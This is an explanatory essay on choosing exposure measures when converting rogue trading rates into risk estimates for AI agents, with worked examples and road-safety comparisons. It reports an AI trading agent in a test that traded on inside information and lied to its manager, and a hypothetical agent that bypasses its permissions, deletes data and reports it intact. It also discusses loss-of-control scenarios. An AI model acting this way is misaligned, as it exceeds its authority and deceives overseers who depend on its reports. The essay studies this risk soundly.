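# Choosing an exposure measure when rogue trading rates are used to estimate AI agent risk

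## What rogue trading is and why its frequency needs a denominator

A rogue trader is an employee who has authority to trade on an employer's behalf and secretly trades beyond it. That authority usually limits which products the trader may buy and sell, for what purpose, and how large a position he may hold. Concealment turns a breach of those limits into rogue trading because it lets a position grow long after a supervisor would have closed it. A large loss alone is not enough, so senior managers who ruin a bank with a bet they were authorized to make are not rogue traders, though they may be reckless.

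Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a British merchant bank, and was authorised only to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. He instead took unauthorised positions in Japanese share and bond futures for two and a half years, and by 27 February 1995 he had lost £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing the positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

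Jérôme Kerviel was a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale who bet on share indices with positions far larger than his limits allowed. In January 2008, the bank revealed that he had lost over $7 billion. This made him the largest rogue trader in history, according to *The Return of the Rogue* (2009) by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec.

Kweku Adoboli worked on the exchange-traded funds desk at the London branch of UBS, a Swiss bank, and hid his real positions behind fictitious offsetting trades. UBS discovered the trading on 14 September 2011 and put the loss at $2.3 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) of the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator.

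Counting rogue trading cases is difficult partly because the size of a loss depends heavily on when it is discovered. Leeson's hidden losses stood at a little over £200 million at the end of 1994 and roughly quadrupled in the next two months; a quarter of the eventual total came on a single day. In early February he had briefly won back everything he had lost since New Year. A trader who stops after such a recovery may never enter the record, so the known cases are the ones that went badly enough to be discovered.

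The employers also contributed to the outcome. UBS reviewed its defences in 2008, after Kerviel, and found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over a long period. In the summer of 2011, Adoboli's desk broke its risk limits four times in about three weeks. The FSA found that on one of those occasions the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit while reminding it to ask permission. Krawiec argues that this is typical, and that the banks in the well-known cases had chosen to ignore warning signs while the profits looked good. The frequency of rogue trading therefore reflects both traders and the controls around them, not just human dishonesty.

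### The principal-agent comparison

Economists would call Leeson an agent and Barings his principal. An agent acts for a principal who cannot fully observe what the agent does or is like. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, distinguishes hidden characteristics, which exist before the relationship begins, from hidden actions, which come afterwards. A bank faces the first problem when it cannot tell at interview which recruit will cheat, and the second when it cannot see which trades are real. Rogue trading mostly involves hidden actions. Leeson's case was extreme because he controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it.

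The problem arises when the principal and the agent have conflicting goals and the principal knows less than the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that, in the idealised economic model, a principal with the same information as the agent can design a contract that makes good conduct the agent's best choice, even when the two want different things.

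An organisation that delegates work to an AI agent is in much the same position as a bank with its traders. It does not know how the agent will behave in situations nobody tested, and its staff will not read every step the agent takes. An AI agent's internal state can be inspected, unlike a trader's, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably infer a model's intentions from it, and that monitoring would stay patchy anyway because it costs money. The second point seems stronger. UBS's own reconciliations found some of the gaps left by Adoboli's trades, and a junior employee accepted his explanation.

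Whether the economics of agency applies to AI beyond this resemblance is disputed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that it does in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and their own influence until humans lose control. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous "agency rents", the extra that an agent earns because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. He finds it plausible that such rents grow roughly in proportion to the activity delegated. Economists have identified many things that make agency harder, including hidden information, noisy outcomes and agents who can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things equal. Their models typically assume perfectly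 rational agents and still produce modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously be worse off for choosing clever advisers. He concludes that the burden of argument is on those who think AI is different.

*And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, by Stuart Armstrong, gives examples of child monarchs deposed by people who governed for them. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, ruled for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that agents in the economics literature behave tolerably because strong institutions punish the worst abuses, and that Hanson's argument holds only if institutions or rivals can do the same to powerful AI systems. A commenter on the post objected that a list of deposed children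 is a biased sample, and that it would be more useful to compare how often child and adult rulers were deposed. The same objection applies to any list of rogue traders.

Other critics of Hanson object to the models themselves. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they cannot show how likely an unforeseen and disastrous action is. Hardly any include an agent more capable than its principal. Their results are also sensitive to the details of the setting, and they usually assume that a court will enforce the contract. These critics think the literature does little to confirm or refute Hanson's view, and they see some promise in new models built with AI in mind. A rejoinder beneath Hanson's post calls this sort of reply a generic excuse, since no literature explores every combination of assumptions.

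Hanson's side has since gained support from *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025), which models an acquisitive superintelligence and finds that it stops short of taking everything under fairly weak conditions. Competition restrains it when humans can flee to a rival system, and otherwise it holds back because it gains more from a productive population than from a ruined one. This result is about incentives in a model, however, and doesn't show how often real systems would depart from it.

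The critics seem to be right about estimating frequency, though for a different reason than the ones they give. Agency theory indicates which conditions make misconduct easier, but the number of cases per year has to be counted. Hanson's remark about scale is more useful here because it effectively proposes a denominator. If losses grow in proportion to the value of the work delegated, then that value is the natural measure of exposure.

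### Which agents, and which harm

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions to complete it, with a language model deciding along the way which actions to take, in what order and how many. An agent doing a financial analyst's job might query a database, fetch market prices, run a calculation and email the result. Developers keep expanding what agents may do without asking; Anthropic, an AI company, gives the example of an agent that runs a shop in an office. There is no consensus on what an agent is, according to Singapore's framework for governing these systems, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), and this makes them harder to count.

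The harm in question is a loss caused by an agent knowingly exceeding its authority. Such an agent is close to what security specialists call an insider. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and notes that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity".

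Honest errors are not rogue trading and should be counted separately. Krawiec distinguishes rogue trading, which is rare and very costly, from "fat finger" mistakes such as a mistyped order, which are common and usually cost little. A frequency that combined the two would consist almost entirely of fat-finger mistakes, while the worst losses would come from rogue trading. The same distinction applies to AI agents. If an agent wipes a database because it misread an instruction, it has made a fat-finger error, however expensive. An agent that finds its permissions forbid the deletion, gets around them, and then reports that the database is intact has acted like a rogue trader such as Leeson.

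Fortune (2023) described an early test that produced behaviour of the second kind in a trading setting. An AI trading agent called Alpha, under pressure to rescue its company, traded on inside information. It then told its manager that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and lied when she asked directly. No real money was at stake and the pressure came from the experimenters' script, so the test shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

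"Knowingly" is the difficult word in the definition. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps this condition. METR scores each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and separately on deception. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) drops the condition and counts any action aimed at a resource outside the permitted set, whatever the agent's intent. Bouke's rule is easier to apply to a computer log, but METR's fits rogue trading better because intent and concealment distinguish a rogue trader from a colleague who merely lost track of a position. Setting a rogue trading rate beside a count made under Bouke's rule would compare a narrow category with a broad one.

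### From a count to a rate

No one appears to have published an estimate of AI agent risk based on the frequency of rogue trading, so the worked figures below illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

The nearest comparison is Q McCallum's "Rogue Operator Threat", the danger that a company gives an AI agent broad reach and too little oversight, and that losses then build up unnoticed as they did at Barings. McCallum expects agents to cause more such problems than traders have, because many more kinds of company will use them, but gives no rate. The argument also covers accumulated mistakes, so it is broader than deliberate overreach. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agent misbehaviour, classifies what agents do using the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. It takes these causes from research on human financial misconduct but does not use rates of fraud.

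A conversion would be most useful in insurance. Yet *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, uses records of cyber, software and AI incidents only to set the scale of losses, and treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims. That caution is sensible because a wiped database costs much the same whoever wiped it, but how often databases are wiped depends on who is using them and how often they have the opportunity.

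Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used historical frequencies to estimate AI risk, though for human extinction and the capture of resources rather than for ordinary losses. His comparison classes include newly dominant species, past inventions and product defects, but not rogue traders or employee fraud. His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. Part of the difficulty was that some of the risks made sense per year and others only per invention.

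Rogue trading poses a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose the world's banks suffered ten large cases in twenty years, or half a case a year. We can't infer anything about AI agents from that rate alone, because it depends on how many traders there were and how much work they did. Ten cases would be alarming among a thousand traders, but very rare among ten million.

Suppose also that 50,000 traders were working throughout. That makes one million trader-years (a trader-year is one trader working for one year), and the rate is one case per 100,000 trader-years. A company that runs 1,000 AI agents for a year and counts each as one trader should expect 0.01 cases that year, or one case per century at that rate.

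The same ten cases can also be divided by the number of decisions. If each trader made 10,000 trades a year, the cases arose from ten billion trades, which is one case per billion. Software works faster, and if each of the company's 1,000 AI agents takes ten million actions a year, they take ten billion between them and the company should expect ten cases every year. This estimate is a thousand times the earlier one, and the entire increase comes from assuming that an agent acts a thousand times as often as a trader and that each action carries the same risk as a trade.

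Measuring exposure in dollars can instead lower the estimate. If the average trader had $100 million to commit and the average AI agent has $1 million, a rate per dollar entrusted gives each agent a hundredth of a trader's risk. The company should then expect one case in ten thousand years.

Direct measurements of AI agents have the same problem. Tests of whether agents cross their boundaries usually report a single figure for a fixed maximum number of steps, and Bouke shows why this figure is not a risk per attempt. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out of its permitted scope at each attempt and a 1% chance of finishing the job properly, a test that allows one attempt would give a breakout rate of 1%, while a test that allows ten would give about 9% for the same agent.

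## The conversion formula and what each denominator assumes

All of these conversions use the same formula. Divide the number of harmful events among humans by the humans' exposure, meaning the amount of activity during which such an event could happen, then multiply by the exposure of the AI agents:

expected AI events = (human events ÷ human exposure) × AI exposure

The part in brackets is the event rate, and the exposure measure in it is the denominator. To turn events into money, multiply by severity, the average size of the loss once an event has happened:

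expected AI loss = expected AI events × severity

Road safety researchers have used this kind of rate for decades. *Definitions and Concepts*, a US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) chapter on pedestrian and cyclist risk, collects definitions of exposure going back to 1973. Most of them amount to the number of opportunities for a crash. Researchers have measured those opportunities in different ways, including hours travelled, distance travelled, trips, streets crossed and the whole census population, usually choosing whatever was feasible to count.

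People who track AI incidents face the same constraint. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving car incidents by the autonomous miles in California's official records. It has no such records for deepfakes, so it estimates use from the number of stars on the main open-source tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### One example, three answers

This invented example keeps the 10 events in 1,000,000 trader-years and the company that runs 1,000 AI agents for a year (1,000 agent-years), but changes the figures for capital and decisions. The average trader had $50 million of delegated capital (money he was formally authorised to commit) and made 5,000 decisions a year. A decision is one action with an effect outside the agent, such as a trade or a payment. Each AI agent has $1 million of delegated capital and makes 500,000 decisions a year.

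Dividing by trader-years gives 0.01 events, as before.

Dividing by capital uses dollar-years, where one dollar-year is one dollar entrusted for one year. The traders had 50 trillion dollar-years, with one event per 5 trillion. The AI agents have 1 billion, so at that rate the company should expect 0.0002 events.

The traders had one event per 500 million decisions, over 5 billion decisions in total. The AI agents make 500 million decisions in their one year, so the company should expect 1 event.

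| Denominator | Human exposure | AI exposure | AI exposure ÷ human exposure | Expected AI events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader-years | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Delegated capital, in dollar-years | 50 trillion | 1 billion | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Decisions | 5 billion | 500 million | 0.1 | 1 |

If events occur independently, the expected count of 1 by decisions means a 63% chance of at least one event during the year. The chance is about 1% by trader-years and 1 in 5,000 by capital. If each event cost the full $1 million entrusted to the agent, the expected annual loss would be $1 million by decisions, $10,000 by trader-years and $200 by capital. The loss per event could be higher, since rogue traders lose far more than they were authorised to risk.

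Each estimate in the table is the exposure ratio beside it multiplied by the ten human events. Two denominators therefore differ by the ratio of their AI-to-human exposure ratios:

estimate by decisions ÷ estimate by capital = 0.1 ÷ 0.00002 = 5,000

If the count of rogue traders rose from ten to twenty, all three estimates would double and the ratios between them would stay the same. The estimates differ only because an AI agent's working year differs from a trader's. If each agent, like a trader, had $50 million and made 5,000 decisions a year, every denominator would give 0.01.

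*Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) applies the same arithmetic to road deaths in England between 2007 and 2009. It reports 61 deaths per billion kilometres among men on foot and 3.8 among male drivers, a sixteenfold gap. It then converts the same deaths to an hourly rate by multiplying each per-kilometre rate by the average speed, 4.2 kilometres an hour on foot and 39 by car. The gap shrinks to less than twofold, because a driver covers about nine times as much ground in an hour. Cycling replaces walking as the deadliest of the three modes for men, at three times the hourly rate for driving.

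### Walking, driving and flying

French data show how far a ranking can depend on the denominator. Haddak (2016), in *Exposure-based road traffic fatality rates by mode of travel in France*, took deaths in 2007 and 2008 from police records and estimated travel from a national survey of 20,200 households. His totals give these rates:

| Mode | Deaths per 100 million trips | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per million hours |
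|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| Walking | 3.7 | 42 | 0.15 |
| Car | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Cycling | 7.5 | 23 | 0.23 |
| Motorcycle or moped | 100 | 115 | 3.6 |

Compared with a car occupant, a pedestrian was 0.7 times as likely to die per trip, about equally likely per hour and 11.6 times as likely per kilometre. The average car trip was 14.4 kilometres and the average walk was 0.9 kilometres, and this sixteenfold difference explains all of the gap between the per-trip and per-kilometre ratios. Walking was safer than cycling per trip and per hour, but more dangerous per kilometre.

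Pedestrians' high risk per kilometre may be partly due to an undercount in the denominator, the distance walked. The survey assigned each mixed trip to its heaviest vehicle, so a walk to the bus stop counted as bus travel. A company that logged only some of its agents' actions would likewise overstate their risk per action.

Motorcycles are the most dangerous mode in every column and public transport is the safest, but the order of the modes in between changes with the denominator. When the difference in risk is large enough, the ranking stays the same under any reasonable denominator.

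Planes and ferries also change rank when the denominator changes from distance to time. The European Transport Safety Council's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) reports 0.035 deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres for flying within the EU and 0.25 for ferries, which makes flying about seven times safer by distance. Per 100 million passenger-hours, it reports 16 deaths for planes and 8 for ferries, which makes flying twice as dangerous by time.

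One response is to choose the measure according to what the traveller holds fixed. The online mathematics magazine Plus recommends deaths per passenger-mile for someone with a set distance to cover, and deaths per hour for someone who plans to travel for three hours by any mode of transport.

Morris (2015), in *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, disagrees and argues for using time as the denominator in every case. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so a rate per mile has speed hidden in its denominator and makes fast travel look safe. If the risk per hour doubles when a driver goes from 50 to 100 miles an hour, the risk per mile is the same at both speeds, which Morris calls absurd. It seems less absurd for a driver with 100 miles to go, who faces the doubled risk for half as long. The argument does establish that speed has to appear somewhere, and that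 a reader who sees only a rate per mile cannot tell how much of it is due to speed. An AI agent that makes a hundred times as many decisions as a trader can likewise look safe per decision and dangerous per year.

Morris has a stronger case against dividing by population. A US government website divided deaths by the total population and reported a risk of death from motor vehicles 13 times that from motorcycles. Far more people travel by car than by motorcycle, and a comparison per hour of travel would show a higher risk for motorcycles.

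### Testing the proportionality assumption

Converting a human rate to AI agents requires two assumptions. The first is that the number of events is proportional to the chosen exposure measure, so that twice the exposure brings twice the events. The second is that the constant of proportionality is the same for humans and AI agents. Researchers can test the first assumption by checking whether human traders with twice the capital or twice the trades produce twice the cases, but they cannot confirm the second with human data alone.

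Aviation provides an example of how to test whether risk is proportional to an exposure measure. In *Measure for Measure*, the statistician Barnett (2007) compares nine airline safety statistics and points out that each rests on assumptions that anyone can check against accident records. If risk were proportional to miles or hours, many fatal accidents would begin at cruising altitude, where long flights spend most of their time. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was cruising when the emergency arose. Nor were these flights unusually long, averaging 626 miles against about 750 for all flights. Barnett concludes that risk depends on the number of flights. By that measure, a journey from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is about three times as risky as a direct flight, though the distance is nearly the same.

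This is more persuasive than Morris's general argument for time because it identifies when the danger occurs. Fifteen accidents is a small sample, but fourteen of them fit the same pattern. The equivalent for rogue trading would be to find out whether cases begin at particular moments, such as after a first concealed loss, or build up evenly over the hours worked.

Accidents are often not proportional to miles driven. According to a paper published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, accidents per mile exaggerate the danger from people who drive little, such as teenagers and the elderly. They do much of their driving on congested city streets, whereas high-mileage drivers do most of theirs on freeways, where driving is simpler and each mile is less risky. A driver who covers half the distance therefore has, on average, more than half the accidents.

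Similarly, crashes on a given road do not rise in a straight line with traffic volume. *Selecting exposure measures in crash rate prediction for two-lane highway segments* (Qin, Ivan and Ravishanker) therefore rejects the ratio of crashes to volume for comparing busy and quiet sites. Some researchers call the usual pattern safety in numbers, which *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* (Elvik, 2013) defines as accidents increasing by a smaller percentage than traffic. Whether something similar holds for an AI agent's decisions is an open question. Later decisions might repeat earlier ones that went well, or each might carry a new risk of error.

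An average rate can also mislead when risk is concentrated in part of the exposure. Morris notes that analysts usually treat risk as uniform across the total they divide by, although a small share of the exposure tends to carry the greatest danger. Suppose all ten events in the example came from the tenth of traders who, like Leeson, also controlled the records of their trades. Those traders would have one event per 10,000 trader-years, and the others would have none. If the company's AI agents also kept their own records, the estimate based on trader-years would be 0.1 events a year, ten times the figure in the table.

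The assumption of a shared constant is harder to defend. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper on safety claims about self-driving cars, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that raw incident counts mix a system's behaviour with the scale of its use. Dividing by miles corrects only for scale. One study they discuss compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers, and the comparison is valid only if geography, road type and operating conditions match. Decisions are harder to compare than miles, which at least have the same length for a person and a computer. A trader's decision may commit millions of dollars, while an AI agent's may update one line of a database, so the same number of decisions can carry very different risks.

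### Each denominator as a choice of exponents

The three estimates are special cases of a more general formula:

expected AI events = human rate per trader-year × agent-years × (capital ratio)^b × (decision ratio)^g

The capital ratio is an AI agent's delegated capital divided by a trader's, here 1/50. The decision ratio is an agent's decisions per year divided by a trader's, here 100. The scaling exponents b and g are the powers to which the two ratios are raised. An exponent of 0 means the measure has no effect on the number of events, and an exponent of 1 means the number of events is strictly proportional to the measure.

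| b (capital) | g (decisions) | Calculation | Expected AI events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 × 1/50 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 × 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 × 1/50 × 100 | 0.02 |

Anyone who quotes a rate per decision therefore assumes that g is exactly 1 and b is exactly 0. That is a strong assumption, and few people would state it explicitly without evidence.

Setting both exponents to 1 makes the risk proportional to capital times decisions. The result, 0.02, is close to the trader-year figure of 0.01 because the agents' smaller budgets and faster pace nearly cancel in this example, so the closeness is not evidence that either figure is right. With $50 million per agent, the same exponents would give 1 event.

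Pedestrian safety researchers already combine measures this way. FHWA's list of exposure measures in use includes the number of pedestrians multiplied by the number of vehicles, which puts an exponent of 1 on each, and the square root of that product, which puts an exponent of one half on each. Setting both b and g to one half in the example gives 0.014 events.

Values between 0 and 1 are plausible, and they change the estimate a lot. If doubling the number of decisions produced only 50% more events, g would be about 0.58. With b at 0, the company would then expect about 0.15 events instead of 1. Each increase of 0.1 in g multiplies the estimate by about 1.6, and each increase of 0.1 in b divides it by about 1.5. Bank loss data provide some measured exponents for size, which are a better guide than guessing 0 or 1.

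A fractional exponent requires more data, however, because an analyst must know how capital is spread among the traders, not just the average. Suppose half the traders had $100 million each and the other half had nothing. If b were 1, they would produce as many events as the same number of traders with $50 million each. If b were one half, they would produce about 30% fewer.

The general formula gives agent-years an exponent of 1, so doubling the number of identical agents doubles the expected number of events. Copies of one model may well fail together, which would concentrate the events in a few days without changing their average number. Any multiplier for speed or capability would also apply to this product, unless the decision ratio already includes it.

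Bank regulators have faced a similar choice for operational risk, the category that includes rogue trading. The international rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) take a proxy for that risk from a bank's financial statements, multiply it by fixed coefficients, and then adjust the result for the bank's average past losses. This adjustment can correct for a poor proxy, but a company that has just begun using AI agents has no loss history to base it on.

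### How much uncertainty comes from the small number of cases

Ten events is a small count, and chance could have made it higher or lower. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for a count of 10 runs from about 4.8 to 18.4. If the true average were at the lower limit, ten or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would ten or fewer if it were at the upper limit. Haddak used the same method for road deaths.

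In the example, the interval is 0.0048 to 0.018 events when converted by trader-years, 0.0001 to 0.0004 by capital and 0.48 to 1.8 by decisions. Each range spans a factor of about four, while the three estimates span a factor of 5,000, and the ranges do not come close to overlapping. A hundred past cases would narrow the interval to between 81 and 122 but would not bring the estimates any closer together. Finding more rogue traders would therefore do little to improve the conversion, unless the new cases also showed how misconduct varies with capital or with the number of trades.

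The Poisson interval is too narrow for rogue trading. It doesn't account for undiscovered cases, and it assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because banks tighten their controls after a scandal and relax them later.

Experience with AI agents could rule out some of the estimates much faster than others. If the true figure were one event a year, a company would have only a 5% chance of going three years without any, so three event-free years would be good evidence against the per-decision estimate. Equally strong evidence against the trader-year estimate would take 300 years, or one year of reliable records from 300 companies of the same size. Lin and colleagues describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where demonstrating a difference in the rate of severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

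### Why loss rates are less stable than event rates

Dividing total losses directly by exposure would give dollars lost per trader-year or per dollar entrusted. This rate would be unstable because losses from rogue trading are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large cases make up most of the total. Suppose nine of the ten events cost $50 million each and the tenth cost $7 billion, roughly what Kerviel lost. The average loss is $745 million. Without the tenth event, the event rate would be a tenth lower, but the average loss would be $50 million and the loss rate would fall by 94%.

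Ferry deaths behave the same way. The Estonia sank in 1994, and no ferry passenger died in EU waters from then until ETSC's figures end in 2001. A death rate for the years just after 1994 would be zero, while one for any short period that included the sinking would make ferries look exceptionally dangerous. ETSC extended its period to 1984–2001 so that a single sinking would affect the rate less.

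When losses are heavy-tailed, adding cases improves an estimate of the average loss less than one would expect. In a common model of heavy tails, the Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^−α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the usual square-root rule for the error in an average no longer applies. With an illustrative α of 1.2, ten times as many cases would reduce the typical error by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 3.2 for data with finite variance. Most small samples also miss the rare giant losses, so their averages are usually too low.

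Event counts avoid this problem by ignoring size, but this can make them misleading. Barnett gives the example of a year with one crash that kills hundreds of people, followed by a year with two accidents that kill one passenger each. The number of fatal accidents doubles, although flying has not become twice as dangerous. Barnett therefore weights each crash by the share of passengers killed, so that the size of the plane does not affect the weight.

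A rogue trading loss has no natural maximum, and its size can depend heavily on when it is discovered, as Leeson's did. The date of discovery doesn't change the number of incidents counted. It is therefore safer to take frequency from the human record and estimate severity separately, from what the AI agents in question could lose.

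## Dividing by trader-years, and what counts as one AI agent

A trader-year represents a year of work by one person, with one set of motives, one career to lose and a working day that ends in the evening. Headcount is a natural measure of exposure if each trader has a separate chance of going rogue, because hiring twice as many similar traders would then double the expected number of cases. This reasoning is weaker if the risk comes mostly from something the traders share, such as a supervisor who never asks questions.

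Most obviously, AI agents lack a career. A court in Singapore sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison, according to Time's *Rogues Gallery*. Querolo (2019), in *Rogues Gallery*, reports sentences of seven years for Adoboli and eight for Yasuo Hamanaka, who lost about $2.6 billion in illicit trades as chief copper trader at Sumitomo, a Japanese trading house. Fear of such sentences already lowers the human rate of rogue trading, and nobody knows what would deter an AI agent in the same way.

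### Whether misconduct rises with headcount

Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2008), in *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, give some evidence on whether bigger workforces produce proportionally more cases. They took 1,159 publicly reported operational losses at 157 US financial firms between 1980 and 2003 and counted how many began at each firm in each month, over 17,290 firm-months. They then modelled the expected monthly count using the firm's market value, debt, profitability, share-price volatility and number of employees, and the state of the economy. Of the 1,159 losses, 180 were internal fraud, the category that includes unauthorised trading.

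With the other variables held constant, losses become more frequent as the number of employees grows, and then less frequent. For internal fraud, the model's coefficients imply a peak at about 20,000 employees. The predicted number of frauds rises by about 18% when the number of employees doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, and falls by about 6% when it doubles from 20,000 to 40,000. If frauds were proportional to the number of employees, they would double in both cases.

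That comparison is a little artificial, because a bank that doubles its staff is usually worth more as well. If market value doubles too, predicted frauds rise by about 77% from the smaller starting point and 42% from the larger one. Predicted frauds therefore scale with overall firm size raised to a power of roughly 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a per-head rate from very large banks would be too low for a small firm.

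Chernobai and colleagues suggest that each extra employee has real control over the money at a small firm but plays only a marginal part at a large one. Their estimates deserve some caution because they count tellers as well as traders, and because the upward part of the curve for internal fraud loses statistical significance once the model includes economic conditions. The curve is clearer for internal losses of all kinds. Employee numbers also dropped out of the main findings later. In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions* (2009), Chernobai, Jorion and Yu instead emphasise market value, financial distress, youth and complexity. The published article, *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (2011), traces most losses to a breakdown of internal control, so headcount may have been partly a stand-in for how well a firm supervised its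 staff.

The 2008 paper also tested whether losses arrive independently once the model has accounted for the firm and the economy. It rescaled time so that the model predicted the same number of losses in every interval, then checked whether the actual counts varied more than chance would explain. Among firms whose own histories fitted the model, losses with external causes mostly passed this test, but internal fraud often failed it. Some of the extra clustering was associated with weak industrial production. Internal frauds were also rarer when the industry had settled many losses in the previous three years, which fits the idea that banks tighten controls after a scandal.

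A trader-year in a complacent period seems to carry more risk than one in a nervous period, and a Poisson interval does not account for this difference.

### A rough rate for the largest banks

A real rate requires cases and traders from the same population. Lists of record trading losses are a poor source of cases because they mix unauthorised trading with bets that management had approved, such as the natural gas bets that lost the hedge fund Amaranth $6.5 billion in 2006. Separate accounts confirm at least five unauthorised cases above $1 billion since 1994. Querolo describes those of Leeson, Hamanaka, Kerviel and Adoboli. Time adds Toshihide Iguchi, who lost more than $1.1 billion at Daiwa Bank over 11 years of trading American bonds.

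The best available headcounts come from Coalition, a research firm that tracks the twelve largest investment banks. The twelve include Société Générale and UBS but not Barings, Daiwa or Sumitomo, so they had two confirmed cases above $1 billion between 2008 and 2025, Kerviel's and Adoboli's.

Desk-by-desk figures in the International Business Times imply that the twelve banks had about 69,000 front-office staff in 2011. Coalition (2020) counted 57,700 in early 2014 and 49,000 in early 2020. Its successor, Crisil Coalition Greenwich, counted 51,000 at the top investment banks in mid-2025. The nearest figure for the start of the period is 60,800 at the ten largest banks in 2009, from the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street employment falls for fourth straight year* (2015). Interpolating between these figures gives roughly 1 million front-office years from 2008 to 2025, and a rate of one case per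 500,000 front-office years.

Most of those people are not traders. About a third advise companies on mergers and on raising money; S&P Global (2024) reports 17,400 such staff in mid-2024. Leaving them out reduces the total to about 700,000 years. The remainder still includes salespeople and researchers, according to Reuters' *More fixed income business but 7 percent fewer traders at big banks*. The last row below uses a guess that one in three of these remaining staff takes positions.

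| Cases counted | Who counts as a trader | Events | Person-years | Rate | Expected events for 1,000 AI agents in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | All front-office staff | 1 | 1 million | 1 per 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Over $1 billion | All front-office staff | 2 | 1 million | 1 per 500,000 | 0.002 |
| Over $1 billion | Sales, trading and research | 2 | 700,000 | 1 per 350,000 | 0.003 |
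| Over $1 billion | One in three of those | 2 | 230,000 | 1 per 120,000 | 0.009 |

The last row comes close to the shared example's rate of 1 per 100,000 only by luck. With two events, the 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 events, so the rate for all front-office staff could be anywhere from 1 per 140,000 to 1 per 4 million. The starting date also matters, because Kerviel's loss came to light in January 2008 and a count that began a year later would have one event instead of two. Frauds that began recently may still be hidden. Half of the internal frauds in Chernobai and colleagues' original sample lasted 20 months or more, and a tenth lasted over six years.

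Lowering the threshold to $100 million worldwide adds more cases. A currency trader at Allfirst Financial, a US bank, lost about $700 million, and currency options traders at National Australia Bank had lost A$360 million by 2004. In 2008, unauthorised trading cost the French savings bank group Caisse d'Epargne about €750 million and the broker MF Global $141 million. A trader at a Singapore subsidiary of Mitsubishi lost $320 million in 2019 on oil derivatives that he disguised as hedges, according to *Op risk data*. Kidder Peabody is a borderline case because Euromoney's *Scandals fraud and losses in the financial markets* lists it for a fraud that booked over $300 million of false profits, which is not quite the same as taking forbidden positions. Even without Kidder Peabody, these cases double the worldwide count from five to ten, and the list is incomplete. Chernobai and colleagues point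 out that larger losses are harder to hide, so public records probably miss a bigger share of the small ones.

This makes it harder to convert rogue trading rates into estimates for AI agents. An AI agent with $1 million to spend is unlikely to lose $1 billion, so most companies need the rate of deliberate overreach of any size, and the data on human traders are worst for that rate.

### Counting by firm instead

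Surveys can find some of the hidden cases, but they usually count firms. A firm-year is one firm operating for one year, however many people it employs. The unit makes sense if the quality of a bank's controls matters more than any one trader's character.

In the first half of 2008, just after Kerviel's exposure, the financial surveillance company Actimize surveyed 25 compliance officers and other experts at investment firms. *More multibillion-dollar rogue trading losses expected* reports that 24% of them had experienced a case of trading fraud at their firm in the previous 12 months, and 44% a case of employee fraud. If each respondent came from a different firm, six of the 25 firms had trading fraud, which gives a rate of at least 0.24 cases per firm-year. The 95% interval for the share of firms affected is 9% to 45%. Half of the respondents also thought that rogue trading worth thousands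 to millions of dollars went unreported at their own firms every year.

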